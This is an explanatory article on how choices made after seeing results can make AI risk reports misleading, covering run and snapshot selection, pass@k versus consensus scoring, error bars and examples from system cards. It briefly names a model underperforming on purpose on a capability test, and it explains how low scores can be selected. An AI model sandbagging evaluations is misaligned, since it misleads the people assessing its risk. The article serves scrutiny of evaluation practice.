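# Analytic flexibility and selective choice of runs, metrics and settings in AI risk reports

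## How choices made after seeing results can mislead

Developers of advanced AI models publish risk reports, which use test results and other evidence to argue how much risk their models pose. A system card is released with a new model and describes its tests, safeguards and known problems. The term "risk report" here also covers the risk sections of system cards, since they serve the same purpose. Developers use these documents to justify releasing a model or using it inside the company. Drawing a conclusion from the raw results involves many small decisions, and a developer who makes them after seeing the results can mislead readers even if every number in the report is correct.

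One example of AI risk reporting comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. Each report must set out the threat models (the specific ways a model might do catastrophic harm), the test results and the protections, followed by an overall judgement of the risk and of whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the reports, and its chief executive and a designated officer give final approval. The company aims for full outside review, but must get it only when a report covers highly capable models and omits important information, or when a trust with oversight of the company requests it. Researchers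 at GovAI, a centre for AI governance, welcomed the reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a gain in transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### From one attempt to a conclusion

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model cannot do a machine-learning engineer's job unaided. It tests the model on 40 engineering tasks (all numbers here are invented). Each try at a task is an attempt, and a run is one attempt at every task under the same settings. The settings include the prompt wording, the computing budget and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A grader passes or fails each attempt, and the score is the percentage of attempts that pass. The developer has also set a threshold of 50%, the score at which its conclusion or its safeguards must change.

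The team does three runs with slightly different settings. The model passes 14 of 40 tasks (35%) in the first, 17 (42.5%) in the second and 21 (52.5%) in the third. Its average, 43%, is below the threshold, but its best run is above it. Then an engineer reads through the third run and finds two passes in which the model copied the answer from a file left on the test machine by mistake. Those passes surely shouldn't count. Without them, the best run drops to 19 tasks (47.5%), and the model is below the threshold on both measures. The developer writes that the model does not have the capability.

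That last sentence is a rule-out claim, which is a claim that test results show a model lacks some dangerous capability or tendency. Real reports rely heavily on such claims. For example, Anthropic (2025) stated in a pilot report on sabotage risk that it had determined Claude Opus 4 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

In the invented story, a competent person could argue for reporting the average or the maximum, for using three runs or one, and for counting or excluding the two doubtful passes. Analytic flexibility is this range of defensible choices in running, scoring and summarising a test, each of which can give a different result. Researchers in other sciences were the first to have to face how much harm it can do.

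### Sixty-one per cent instead of five

Psychologists conventionally call a finding "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. When there is no real effect, one study in twenty should therefore still report a false positive. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) tested how that rate changes when researchers can make decisions as they go. They simulated 15,000 random samples in which no effect existed, using a baseline experiment with two groups of 20 observations each, and counted how often at least one of several ordinary analyses was significant.

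| What the simulated researcher was free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 gave nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% |
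| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

If *k* tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant by luck at the 0.05 level is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*, which is 14% for three tests. The rate in the first row of the table is lower than 14% because the measures overlap. The rate in the last row is what a researcher would get from about 18 independent tests, but it took only four freedoms, each of which looks minor on its own.

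Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment that produced an impossible result. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, a significant difference (p = .040). This account is true but incomplete. The study included 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, and they also answered several other questions. The researchers checked the results after every ten participants or so, with no rule for when to stop. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, it was far from significant (p = .33).

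Looking back at their article, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach statistical significance. They said everyone knew this was wrong, but only in the way that jaywalking is wrong. They attributed the habit to ambiguity about the right analysis and a desire for a particular answer, and thought it required no malice.

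The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken thought even this picture made the process seem too deliberate. Words like "fishing" and "p-hacking" suggest trying analyses until one gives the desired result, so researchers who know they ran only one analysis will conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, therefore distinguished four procedures. Below, *y* stands for the data, *T* for the test and φ for all the choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons.

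- *T*(*y*): there is one possible test, and the researcher performs it.
- *T*(*y*; φ): there are many possible tests, and the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the researcher performs a single test, but would have performed a different one had the data come out differently.
- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): the researcher performs many tests and reports the best. This is fishing.

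"The Garden of Forking Paths" (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that most of the problem comes from analysis choices that depend on the data. Researchers accused of fishing for significant results reply that they did only one analysis. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a test's 5% false positive rate holds only if they would have done the same analysis whatever the data showed.

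The engineer who found the leaked answer file was doing this. Striking out the two passes was correct, but the engineer was reading the third run's transcripts because its score was alarming. If the score had been 40%, perhaps nobody would have opened them. Nobody checked that run's 19 failures for the opposite fault, such as a tool that crashed just as the model was about to succeed. The correction was careful and made in good faith, but checking only the passes could only lower the score.

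Gelman and Loken observe that having many possible analyses would matter much less if the real differences were large and the measurements precise. A model that passes one task out of 40 is below a threshold of 20 under nearly any reasonable scoring rule. Flexibility in scoring matters when results are noisy and close to the threshold. Flexibility in the settings can matter even when they aren't, because a different scaffold or a larger budget can change what the model can do.

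### Outcomes that changed on the way to print

Besides choosing how to analyse results, a developer can choose which ones to show. Selective reporting means choosing what to present based on how the results came out. Outcome switching, a related practice, means replacing the planned measure or success criterion with another after seeing the results.

Both are hard to see from outside, because a published article contains only what its authors included. Clinical trials allow a check, because investigators have to write a protocol and submit it to an ethics committee before they start. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared protocols that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the resulting journal articles. The comparison covered 102 trials, 122 articles and 3,736 outcomes, where an outcome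 is anything a trial compares between its groups, such as pain or survival.

A trial's primary outcome is the one meant to settle whether the treatment works. Of the 82 trials that defined one, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy: the investigators had dropped a primary outcome, demoted it, promoted another in its place or introduced a new one. None of the articles mentioned the change. The odds of being fully reported were also higher for statistically significant outcomes than for others, 2.4 times as high for measures of benefit and 4.7 times for measures of harm, although the second figure rests on only 18 trials and is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 12). The odds would be 2.4 times as high if, for example, investigators fully reported 71% of their significant outcomes and 50% of the others. When Chan and colleagues asked the investigators whether they had left any outcomes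 out, 49 replied, and 42 of them said no even though they had.

Among the 51 trials with discrepancies, 16 had changed in favour of significant results and 14 in favour of non-significant ones, with the rest mixed or unclear. The study also did not record which treatment a significant difference favoured, so it is evidence of a preference for significant results, and much weaker evidence of a preference for results that favour the drug. Some changes may have had sound reasons, such as a measurement that proved impossible to take. The study does firmly establish that switching was common and that readers had no means of noticing it.

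Readers of AI risk reports are often in a worse position because they may have no protocol to compare the report with. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. That may well be right, given how fast capabilities are changing, but it leaves the choice of evaluations open until the data have been collected.

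### Cheap reruns, and a preference for low numbers

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares fields of research by how many defensible choices they allow and how much it costs to try another one. Experiments on people allow many choices, but recruiting and paying participants is slow and expensive, which limits how many a researcher can try. Standard machine-learning benchmarks cost little to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave less to choose. Behavioural experiments with AI agents combine many choices with a low cost of trying them. The researcher can vary the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of retries, the treatment of refusals, the parsing of answers and the statistics, and running another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies.

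These choices multiply, so twelve prompt wordings, four computing budgets, three rules for retries and three ways of grading already make 432 versions of one test. A published paper typically contains one of them. Vaccaro's simulation, on a well-known bias in human judgement, led to opposite conclusions depending on the version. Cost doesn't limit how many versions of an automated test researchers can try. It still does for some risk tests, such as a study in which biologists work beside a model for weeks, which costs about as much as any study with human participants.

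Leaderboards and risk reports also differ in which results developers would like to see. On a leaderboard, they want a high score. In a risk report, they usually want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities or a low rate of misbehaviour, although in tests of safeguards they hope for a high rate of blocked requests. A single system card can contain both a coding test meant to impress customers with a high score and a test of the model's ability to help build weapons, where a low score is meant to reassure other readers.

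This reversal makes a misleading score easier to produce. To inflate a leaderboard score, somebody has to try prompts, tune the scaffold and pick the best result. But a team that stops elicitation early (the effort to get a model's best performance on a test) will get a lower score without having selected anything.

Developers have an incentive to report convenient results, but they do publish inconvenient ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used its August 2026 Risk Report to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Still, it is reasonable to start by assuming that undisclosed choices probably lean toward lower estimates of risk.

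### Why a low score proves so little

If a model completes a dangerous task once under fair conditions, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused or underperformed on purpose, or the prompt may have been poor, the budget too small, a tool broken or the grader too strict.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) draws on laboratory biology to argue that a result holds for the conditions of the experiment, and that a broader claim needs further evidence. The paper's example is a test in which a model looks for errors planted in published laboratory protocols. A good score is not direct evidence that the model can help a person rescue a failed experiment, and a model that misses the planted errors might still be a useful assistant at the bench.

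An example with invented numbers illustrates the weakness and how selection affects it. The miss rate, *m*, is the chance that a model with the capability scores below the threshold. Assume for simplicity that a model without the capability always scores below it. A low score then multiplies the odds that the model is capable by *m*. With a miss rate of 10%, someone who began at 30% (odds of 3 to 7) ends up at about 4%, which is a reasonable basis for ruling out the capability.

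Suppose the developer instead tests under five settings and publishes only the lowest score. A capable model will then look safe if any one of the five tests misses. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5, or 41%. This is the psychologists' formula with the miss rate in place of the 5%. The correct estimate is now about 15%, but a reader who sees one low score and doesn't know about the other four will still calculate 4%.

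Publishing the highest of the five would have the opposite effect. All five tests would have to miss a capable model, which on the same assumptions happens once in 100,000 times. That figure is not credible in practice, because misses are not independent. A model that refuses the task, or a scaffold with a broken tool, will probably fail under all five settings. Taking the maximum also produces some false alarms, which the example assumes away. Even so, publishing the highest score makes a miss less likely. The strongest evidence for a rule-out claim is a low *best* score after a serious effort to raise it.

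A model that does nothing wrong in 100 trials could still misbehave up to about 3% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate matters a great deal for a system that acts millions of times a day.

For these reasons, a sound case for ruling out a risk usually relies on more than the developer's scores. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. METR would likely have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of further evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

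### What is not selective choice

Selective choice differs from fabrication, which means reporting a number that no run produced. Selective choice requires no invented data, so checking the published numbers against the logs will not expose it.

Unlike selective choices, honest mistakes give no reason to expect that they will favour one conclusion. For example, six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one test setting from a limit of one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to an unlimited budget. Such mistakes can matter, but across a report they would tend to cancel out, while the effects of selection accumulate.

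Exclusions are hard to judge when there is a good reason for them. Simmons and colleagues grant that interpreting a finding correctly may require leaving some observations out, and the two leaked answers in the invented example were clearly not evidence of skill. But such a decision is sound only if the team would also have made it had the score fallen on the other side of the threshold. Outsiders can't observe that, though they can check whether the developer scrutinized passes and failures equally and reported the score both with and without the exclusion.

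*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists dozens of practices that fall short of fraud, grouped under contamination, cherrypicking and misreporting. The examples come mostly from evaluations of language models on public benchmarks, where developers are tempted to make their models look good, so each practice has to be reconsidered before it is applied to a risk report. Contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, inflates scores, which is at least a cautious error when a report is trying to rule out a dangerous capability. Developers can make a rival system look weak on a leaderboard by spending less effort on it than on their own, but in a risk report the system that gets too little effort may be their own.

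Most ways of cherrypicking leaderboard results also work in risk reports, except that the developer would select for low scores instead of high ones. A developer can choose among runs and versions of a model, ways of combining repeated attempts, graders, subsets of tasks, prompts, tools and computing budgets. In a risk report, the developer can also move the threshold, an option that hardly exists on a leaderboard because there is no pass mark.

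## Choosing which runs and model versions to report

A developer that runs a test five times, or on five versions of a model, has five scores and must decide which to publish. The further apart the scores are, the more it can gain by choosing among them. Scores for AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) can be far apart even when nothing about the test has changed.

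### Why two runs of one model disagree

A language model writes by repeatedly picking its next token at random, favouring more likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Two runs can still differ at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, because tiny rounding differences arise from the hardware and from how the server groups requests.

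Small early differences between an agent's runs can grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) tested three open models on the 500 software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They used two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One set-up at temperature zero scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and went on to try different solutions.

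Longer tasks give agents more chances to make mistakes. In one case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace software, the same model earned 19 of 28 points on a task in one run and none in another. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications. The testing setup also adds variation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts, retry rules and slow outside services among the causes.

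### The standard error of a score

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly how far a score typically lands from the value it is meant to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate it for language models, treating the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model passes a share *s* of *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a score of 50% on 50 tasks, that is √(0.25/50), or about 7 points, and the conventional 95% interval runs from 36% to 64%. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

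This formula understates the uncertainty when tasks come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that intervals based on the normal curve are also unreliable with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and recommend methods that work better on small tests. Many tests of dangerous capabilities have far fewer tasks than that.

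The standard error mixes two kinds of luck. Let *x* be the model's chance of passing a particular task, and σ² the variance that comes from making a single attempt at it. Then the variance of the score is

(Var(*x*) + E[σ²]) / *n*.

The first term reflects which tasks happened to be in the test, and the second reflects how the attempts happened to go. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. Repeating each task *K* times divides the second term by *K* but doesn't change the first. Miller gives an example where the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

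Someone who picks among runs on the same tasks can exploit only the second kind of luck. If a model always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, every run scores 50%, and picking among them can't change the result. The 7 points in the example are therefore a maximum, reached when the model has a 50% chance of passing each task. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs on 500 tasks. For similar agents on 50 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2 to 6 points.

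Miller advises developers against lowering the temperature to steady the scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variance. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0. A risk report that used temperature 0 to get steadier scores would have lowered that model's measured capability by about a third.

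Averaging several runs is safer than relying on one. Comparing models task by task also helps when the claim is that a new model is no more capable than the last one. On a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models tested once on separate samples of problems must differ by 11 points before the difference is significant. If both models are given the same problems and their scores are averaged over several attempts, 2 to 4 points are enough.

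### The best and worst of five

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, and the developer does several independent runs. The middle columns below give the average scores of the best and worst runs. The last column is for a stronger model that has a 60% chance of passing each task, so the developer should report it as above a 50% threshold.

| Runs | Average best score | Average worst score | Chance that the 60% model has a run below 50% |
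|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | 11% |
| 5 | 58% | 42% | 26% |
| 10 | 61% | 39% | 45% |
| 20 | 63% | 37% | 69% |

A developer with five runs can make the 50% model look like a 58% or a 42% model by choosing which run to report, without altering any results. The stronger model gets a misleadingly low score in one run out of 17, so a set of five runs includes at least one such score about a quarter of the time.

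These figures assume the coin-toss case. If the standard deviation between runs were 4 points instead of 7, the 60% model would almost never fall below 50%. A 55% model would still do so in about 7% of runs, and a set of five runs would include at least one such result 29% of the time. Less noise narrows the range of models that a developer can misreport by picking a run, but the problem is just as bad within that range.

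### Versions of a model as extra tries

Developers can also choose from many versions of a model. They save copies during training, called snapshots, and fine-tune the same base model in different ways. The scores of these versions differ partly by chance and partly because the versions differ in ability.

The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't show how much Meta gained. Several of them disclosed that they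 work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

To measure how much such a policy could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four competing models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the gap was well within the noise, but a company could still have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In the researchers' simulations, the best score also rose with the number of versions. The researchers report the size of this effect inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

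A developer has less room to select a favorable score from related model versions than from independent runs, because related versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Suppose five equally good versions each have a 50% chance of success at each of 50 tasks, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The highest of the five scores would average 56% and the lowest 44%, compared with 58% and 42% for independent runs. Differences in ability between the versions would widen this range.

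Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, worked out how to judge a published score when nobody outside the company knows how many versions it tried. In their model, a company privately scores *k* versions and submits the best, which then beats some fixed competitor by a margin *M*. The sceptical hypothesis is that none of the versions is truly better than the competitor. The largest lucky margins arise when every version is exactly as good as the competitor, so Yang and Chen calculate the chance of a margin above *m* in that case:

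Pr(*M* > *m*) = E[1 − Φ((*m* − *G*)/√(1 − ρ))^*k*].

Here each score has a standard deviation of 1, ρ is the correlation between the versions' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *G* is the luck that all the margins share, including the competitor's luck. Once *G* is fixed, the remaining luck is independent for each version, so the chance that all *k* margins stay below *m* is the chance that one does, raised to the power *k*. The formula averages this result over the possible values of *G*.

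An outsider knows neither *k* nor ρ, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each assumed minimum correlation, the largest number of hidden versions at which the published margin would still be significant. A point on the resulting sensitivity curve might mean that the margin would still be significant with as many as 17 hidden versions, provided that every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not estimate how many versions the company tried.

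Across the illustrative range of correlations, 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent tries. A single try needs a margin of 1.64 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level (counting only luck in the company's favour). Five independent tries need about 2.3 and nineteen need about 2.8. So the similarity of the versions reduces the correction, but choosing among them still requires a larger margin than a single try does.

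It is easy to overestimate how similar the versions are. Yang and Chen fine-tuned one small model in five ways and tested the results on two benchmarks. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between versions was 0.90. But leaderboards commonly give each benchmark equal weight, regardless of its size. With equal weights, the correlation between the combined scores was only 0.46. The smaller benchmark, with 1,319 maths problems, accounted for 91% of the variance in the combined score, and the versions agreed much less on it than on the other benchmark's 14,042 questions. The correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated the larger benchmark's 57 subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample, so the equal-weight figure also depends on an analyst's choice.

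Yang and Chen then audited 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than another company's model ranked next to it. In 391 cases, the margin was not significant even assuming the company had tried only one version. The median margin was 0.17 standard errors. None of the other three claims passed the main test when Yang and Chen assumed 27 hidden versions with a correlation of at least 0.56, though the method did not apply to one of them, and a cruder correction still supported that claim. Hidden selection was therefore a secondary problem on this leaderboard, because noise alone could explain nearly every margin.

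### When the lowest score is the convenient one

The same mathematics applies when a developer wants a low score. Suppose it wants to show, at the 5% level, that a model's true pass rate is below 50%, using one run on 50 coin-toss tasks. The score must be about 38% or lower. If the developer instead reports the lowest score from 27 related versions, that threshold should drop to about 30% to 34%, based on Yang and Chen's range of 5 to 19 independent tries.

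Choosing among model versions raises a problem that choosing among repeated runs does not, because the version a company reports on may not be the one it releases. A high leaderboard score for one version is at least evidence of what the company can build, but evidence that one version lacks a dangerous capability is of little use if the company releases another. If the company releases the version that scored lowest, perhaps because it seemed safest, that version's score was probably also a little low by chance. The company can remove this bias by doing a new set of runs on the chosen version and reporting the results whatever they are.

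Yang and Chen's guarantee also assumes that the developer fixed its set of versions before seeing any results, so it does not cover new versions made in response to the test. When Anthropic worked on the safeguards of Claude Opus 4, for example, its testers passed findings to the team that was still fine-tuning the model. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes later scores on the same tests harder to interpret.

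### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

Anthropic's system cards contain enough detail to show both good and bad practice. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published in 2025, describes tests of six snapshots, some of which did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. Anthropic gave its chief executive and board the highest score that any snapshot had achieved, which is the cautious choice for a rule-out claim. The public mostly saw the final model's scores, which can only be the same or lower. Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4. The final model's scores are also reasonable to report, since people use that model, but readers could not check the company's decision against the figures behind it.

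The company had partly changed this by February 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the highest score across all snapshots for each automated test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also disclosed that it ran 30 trials of every autonomy test and reported the maximum for most of the tests. When the model's best result on a virology task was 0.79, Anthropic described it as being at the threshold of 0.8 rather than below it.

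Human trials are harder to repeat for every snapshot. In an uplift trial, people attempt a dangerous task on paper with or without the model's help, which can take days. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran these trials on an earlier snapshot and did not repeat them on the final model, but checked that the final model's automated scores fell within the earlier snapshot's range. It also used an earlier snapshot for the Claude Opus 4.6 trials, and again relied on automated tests to show that the snapshot was comparable to the final model.

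One argument for using the earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6 as a substitute is that it had no safety training to make it refuse, so in that respect it was the more dangerous of the two. But in the same system card, Anthropic reported that the model had largely saturated its most advanced automated biology tests, scoring too high for them to help rule anything out. Two snapshots that score near the top of a scale will look alike even if one is considerably more capable. To show that an old snapshot is a fair substitute, a developer needs tests that could have revealed a difference.

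Some results rest on very few trials. Anthropic reported four trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one task, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time. Even 30 trials can leave a close result unsettled. Another test asked models to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had decided that a success rate under 20% would help to rule out the ability to do software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, but a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would succeed in four or fewer 26% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the result was close, and its next model, Claude Opus 4, crossed the threshold by succeeding in 15 of 46 trials.

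Developers can also choose the number of runs. Anthropic's criterion for a set of 42 hard programming tasks was an average over 10 runs, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it reported an average over 20. The model solved 23% of the tasks against a threshold of 50%, so the extra runs did not change the conclusion. They could have if the score had been near the threshold, for the same reason that false positives increased in Simmons and colleagues' simulations when researchers could add participants after looking at the results.

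Developers also differ over whether to report the best run, the average or the state in which a run ended. These figures can differ widely on tasks where the model improves a program step by step. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to speed up the training of a small language model, in one run it reached a speedup of more than seven times, then broke its working code and finished slower than it had started. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic took the best speedup within each run and averaged across runs. The average was 2.993 times, below the threshold of 4, although the best single run was above it. Anthropic's own rule applied the threshold to an average, and Anthropic labelled the figure clearly. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reported a speedup of 34 times on this test without saying beside the figure whether it was an average or a maximum. The omission is harmless at 34, but if the figure had been close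 to 4, readers would have needed to know which it was to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Another result in the Opus 4.6 system card was much closer, with the model solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming tasks, just short of the threshold of 22.5. If each task were a coin toss, the standard error of a ten-run average would be about 1.1 tasks, even before allowing for the choice of tasks. The best of the ten runs would probably have been above the threshold. A higher average would have changed little, because Anthropic had already adopted the security standard tied to this test. The criterion again specified 10 runs, but ten whole-number scores cannot average 21.24, and neither can thirty. Anthropic may have done some other number of runs, or dropped some attempts because of technical faults, and a list of the score from each run would show which.

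## Turning repeated attempts into one score

When a model has tried every task ten or thirty times, the developer must turn the passes and failures into one score. Several standard measures do this, and they can give very different scores for the same attempts.

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Developers usually estimate it by averaging over all their attempts, so an "average over 10 runs" is a pass@1 score. A more lenient measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Consensus@*k* grades only the most common answer among *k* attempts. The strictest measure is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls pass^*k*.

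That guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and makes three attempts. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. If the task is a yes-or-no question, the majority answer will be right 84% of the time. A developer could accurately report 42%, 75%, 84% or 98% for this agent.

### Estimating pass@k

A developer could measure pass@5 by making five attempts at each task and checking whether any succeeded, but the result would be noisy. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and calculate pass@5 from those. The obvious formula is 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*. Chen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, that this gives the wrong answer on average. They used a different estimator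 for each task:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the model's *n* attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of its *n* − *c* failures. The fraction is therefore the share of sets of *k* attempts that contain no success.

Suppose a model succeeds once in 10 attempts and the developer wants to estimate pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. There are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 attempts, and 126 of them include the success, so the estimate is 0.50. The more obvious method, which treats the observed 10% success rate as the true rate, gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41.

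The lower figure, 41%, would be the correct pass@5 if the developer knew that the model's true success rate was 10%, but the developer has only the results of ten attempts. A model with that rate will often have no successes in ten attempts, and sometimes two or three. Averaged over all possible results, the simpler formula gives 35%, while the estimator from Chen and colleagues gives the correct 41%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the simpler formula therefore makes the model look safer than it is, even if nobody intended that.

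The estimator is unbiased but can be noisy, especially when *k* equals *n*. In that case, it gives 100% for a task the model solved at least once and 0% for any other. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a developer that makes 30 attempts and reports pass@30 will count the task as solved about 45% of the time.

### The same average, different verdicts

A model's pass@*k* depends on how its successes are spread across tasks, so pass@1 alone is not enough to calculate it. For example, two models could both have a pass@1 of 10%. The "even" model has a 10% chance of solving each task, while the "uneven" model has a 20% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

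| Attempts per task (*k*) | Even model's pass@*k* | Uneven model's pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 7 | 52% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 30 | 96% | just under 50% |

With a threshold of 50%, both models count as safe under pass@1, but only the uneven model does under pass@10. The even model crosses the threshold at seven attempts. A developer that chose *k* after seeing these results could therefore report the even model as above or below the same threshold, using the same attempts. The uneven model stays below 50% however many attempts it gets, because it can't solve half of the tasks.

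Real models can differ in this way too. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework. One relevant benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose only from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving every task on each attempt, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. Apparently, Sol could rarely or never do most of the tasks it failed at first, while Astra failed nearly all of its by chance and could solve them on a retry.

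### When voting lowers a score

Consensus@*k* magnifies a model's existing tendency to get a question right or wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five answers will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 31 about 87%. But if each answer is right only 40% of the time, the wrong answer usually wins the vote, and the score falls to 32% with five answers and about 13% with 31.

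On questions with more possible answers, the outcome also depends on how much the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model gets a question right 10% of the time. If it usually gives the same wrong answer, consensus@10 will be close to zero. If no two of its wrong answers match, the correct answer wins the vote whenever it appears at least twice, which happens in about 26% of sets of ten. A developer that wants a low score on a hard test may therefore get one by choosing consensus, but it can't be sure of this without looking at the answers.

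Consensus makes sense for multiple-choice questions because pass@*k* rewards guessing. A model that chose at random among four options would score 97% on pass@12. Pass@*k* makes more sense for a task such as breaking into a test server, where blind guessing is much less likely to work.

### One success in ten, or an average

Anthropic has used two of these measures to judge whether its models can do long software tasks unaided. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, described a test of tasks that would take an expert 2 to 8 hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in 10 tries, and would reach the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily to succeed much more often.

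By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, Anthropic was testing this ability with the 42 hard programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its criterion was an average above 50%, which is a pass@1 rule. Anthropic cited the model's low average as part of its argument that the model could not do a wide range of such work.

The two rules can give very different results. If every task were equally hard for a model, it would meet the 2023 rule with a pass@1 of 6.7%, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 is about 50%. The rule for Claude 3.7 Sonnet required a pass@1 more than seven times as high. But a model that always solves some tasks and never solves the others gets the same score under both rules.

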